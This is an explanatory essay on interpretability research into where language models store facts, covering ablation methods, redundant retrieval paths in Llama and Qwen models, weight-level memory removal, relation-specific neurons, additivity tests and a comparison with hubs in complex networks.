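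How localized a model's knowledge looks also depends on how the subject in the prompt is disturbed. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaced the usual random noise with the constant that does the least harm on average. With noise, most parts of the network had small positive effects, which looked like distributed storage. With the best constant, a few parts had large effects and most had almost none. For windows of five attention layers at the last token, the largest effect was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise.

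Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for backups one fact at a time. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German". They let only some layers process Merkel's name and fed the others activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough to retrieve the fact. They then used a search to skip as many layers as possible without changing the answer.

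The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the initial embedding as one step. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, it found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen3. The second paths were longer. For about a third of the facts, a path could combine early layers from one of the two paths with later layers from the other.

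This is much better evidence of redundancy than a damage curve, because it concerns individual facts. It also avoids the problem of the missing constant, since the replacement activations come from an ordinary prompt. But one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has more than 200 million weights, so a fact that needs five layers might still depend on only a few weights in each. Hochman and colleagues also point out that the model may use the second path only when something has disturbed the first.

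Kwon and colleagues tried to isolate memories in the weights themselves. For each layer, they estimate the part of the weight matrix W that belongs to a target set of facts as

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where Σ⁺ records which directions the layer's inputs take for the target facts, Σ⁻ does the same for everything else, and † stands for a generalized inverse. If target inputs account for 90% of the squared size along some direction, the formula assigns 90% of the weights' effect along that direction to the target. Subtracting W⁺, or a scaled version of it, should remove the memory.

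In Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on facts about invented authors, this lowered a measure of exact memorization from 1.0 to 0.028 for the facts chosen for removal. A combined measure of the model's remaining usefulness fell only from 1.0 to 0.926. The changes were largest in the query, key and gate matrices.

The removal was selective, but it was not confined to a few weights. A direction combines many inputs, so removing it can slightly change every weight in a row. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) similarly describes memorized text as hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed, yet finds that directions related to reciting it are concentrated in some early and late layers. A memory can therefore be fairly separate from other memories and still involve many weights. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may also be easier to isolate than those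 learned over trillions of tokens.

### Neurons for a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as "is the CEO of", regardless of the company. They counted each output of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer as a neuron, which gives 835,584 in Llama 2 7B, and scored each one by how well its activation distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about others. For each of 12 relations, they set the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects had not appeared in the scoring prompts.

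Zeroing the 3,000 neurons for a relation lowered accuracy on that relation in most cases, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons had little effect. Zeroing a relation's neurons usually affected other relations less. The sets for a person's father and a person's mother shared 2,053 neurons, and zeroing the father set also lowered accuracy on questions about mothers. Sometimes accuracy on another relation rose, perhaps because the zeroed neurons had been interfering with it.

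Some relations depended on far fewer neurons than others. Zeroing 50 neurons reduced the model's accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%. On people's occupations, it was still about 20% accurate with 50,000 zeroed. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers need fewer neurons.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, 103 answers survived zeroing the top 1,000 neurons but not the top 3,000. When the researchers restored the first 1,000 and zeroed only the other 2,000, just 25 of those answers failed. The other 78 failed only when both groups were zeroed, which fits the idea that several neurons support a fact together. It also fits a simpler account in which each neuron adds a little to the right answer's lead, and the answer changes once the lead is gone.

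Facts that survived tended to be more common in Dolma, a large open text collection that stood in for Llama 2's undisclosed training data. The difference was statistically significant for the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not for the 7B model (p = 0.11). More frequent facts may have more support, but the evidence is weak.

These neurons are much more specific than super weights, but they probably don't store the facts. They respond to the same relation in prompts about different people or companies, so they may detect which relation a prompt asks about. If the model couldn't detect that a prompt asks for a company's CEO, it would fail to name the CEO even if the name were intact in its weights.

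Zeroing the top 50,000 neurons for company headquarters, about 6% of the total, brought accuracy on all 12 relations close to zero, apparently by removing something they all depend on. Liu and colleagues suspect that the set included neurons needed to generate any text. Setting the neurons to their average activations instead of zero would test this. If only headquarters questions still failed, the failures on other relations would have come from removing the neurons' constant average contribution.

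### Separate heuristics or one model

A related question is whether a language model is a collection of separate heuristics or has a more unified model of the world. For geography, the heuristics might be associations such as "Tokyo" with "Japan" and "Lyon" with "France". A unified model might be something like an internal map that the network uses to answer questions about countries, distances and directions.

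It seems natural to expect separate heuristics to fail one by one and a unified model to fail all at once. Super weights would then be evidence of unity and pruning tolerance evidence of separate heuristics, in the same network. But both kinds of model could need the massive activation. Let S be 1 when the shared constant is present and 0 when it is missing. The performance of a collection of heuristics might be

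S × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

and that of a unified model S × U. Both fall to zero with S, regardless of what is in the second factor. A unified model can also fail gradually if it has spare capacity, for example if the network averages a hundred noisy copies of the same map.

A better test is whether damage is additive. If two groups of parts, A and B, contain separate heuristics for different questions, removing both should raise the average loss by about the sum of the increases from removing each alone. But a shared constant with backups can make this test unreliable. In the invented example below, A and B each contain one of two sources of the constant.

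| Parts removed | Increase in loss, constant allowed to vanish | Increase in loss, constant kept at its average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 8.0 | 0.5 |

A and B look like two halves of a single mechanism in the middle column, but their effects add in the last column. This problem can arise in real models. Llama 3.2 1B has four critical neurons, and removing them does great damage only when all four are removed together.

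Mean ablation is a good way to preserve the constant, because it removes the information in A and B but keeps the average values that later layers depend on. An experimenter who deletes weights would instead have to reset the massive activations to their usual values after each deletion, and in Llama-7B even that would preserve only part of the support.

Even with the support intact, additivity is only suggestive evidence. Small enough changes to any smooth function have nearly additive effects, so the removals have to be large. Separate heuristics can also break additivity if they back each other up. For example, if two rules both produce "Japan", removing one has no effect, but removing both loses the answer. The pattern of errors is more informative, because damage to an internal map should disturb a city's country, distance and direction together, including in questions unlike any in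 training, while damage to one association should leave the others intact. A damage curve averages these errors together, so it can't distinguish a map from separate associations.

### Random loss and the loss of hubs

Other kinds of networks also survive random damage and fail under targeted damage. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, studied networks like the World Wide Web, in which most nodes have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. Removing 5% of the nodes at random hardly changed the typical distance between the remaining ones, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it.

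The comparison with language models is reasonable up to a point. In both cases, a few parts matter far more than the rest, so random removals usually miss them.

Removing a hub does damage because the hub has so many links, whereas removing a super weight does damage because of the size of the signal it produces. Counting connections would not identify super weights, since every weight connects one input to one output and every intermediate value in a down-projection connects to the same number of coordinates.

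Removing hubs from a network also breaks or lengthens the routes between other nodes. Deleting a super weight from a transformer closes almost no routes, because the residual stream still carries each token's vector past every block. But later layers receive the vectors at the wrong scale or in a form they can't use.

The damage can also build up differently. Each hub lost from the web removes more routes, but the critical neurons in Llama 3.2 1B behave more like backups for one another, so losing some does little damage while enough others remain.

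Mean ablation shows the clearest difference between massive activations and network hubs. Llama 2 7B works normally when its four massive activations are fixed at their average values. A hub carries traffic that changes all the time, so it would be useless to the nodes that depend on it if it always sent the same average message.
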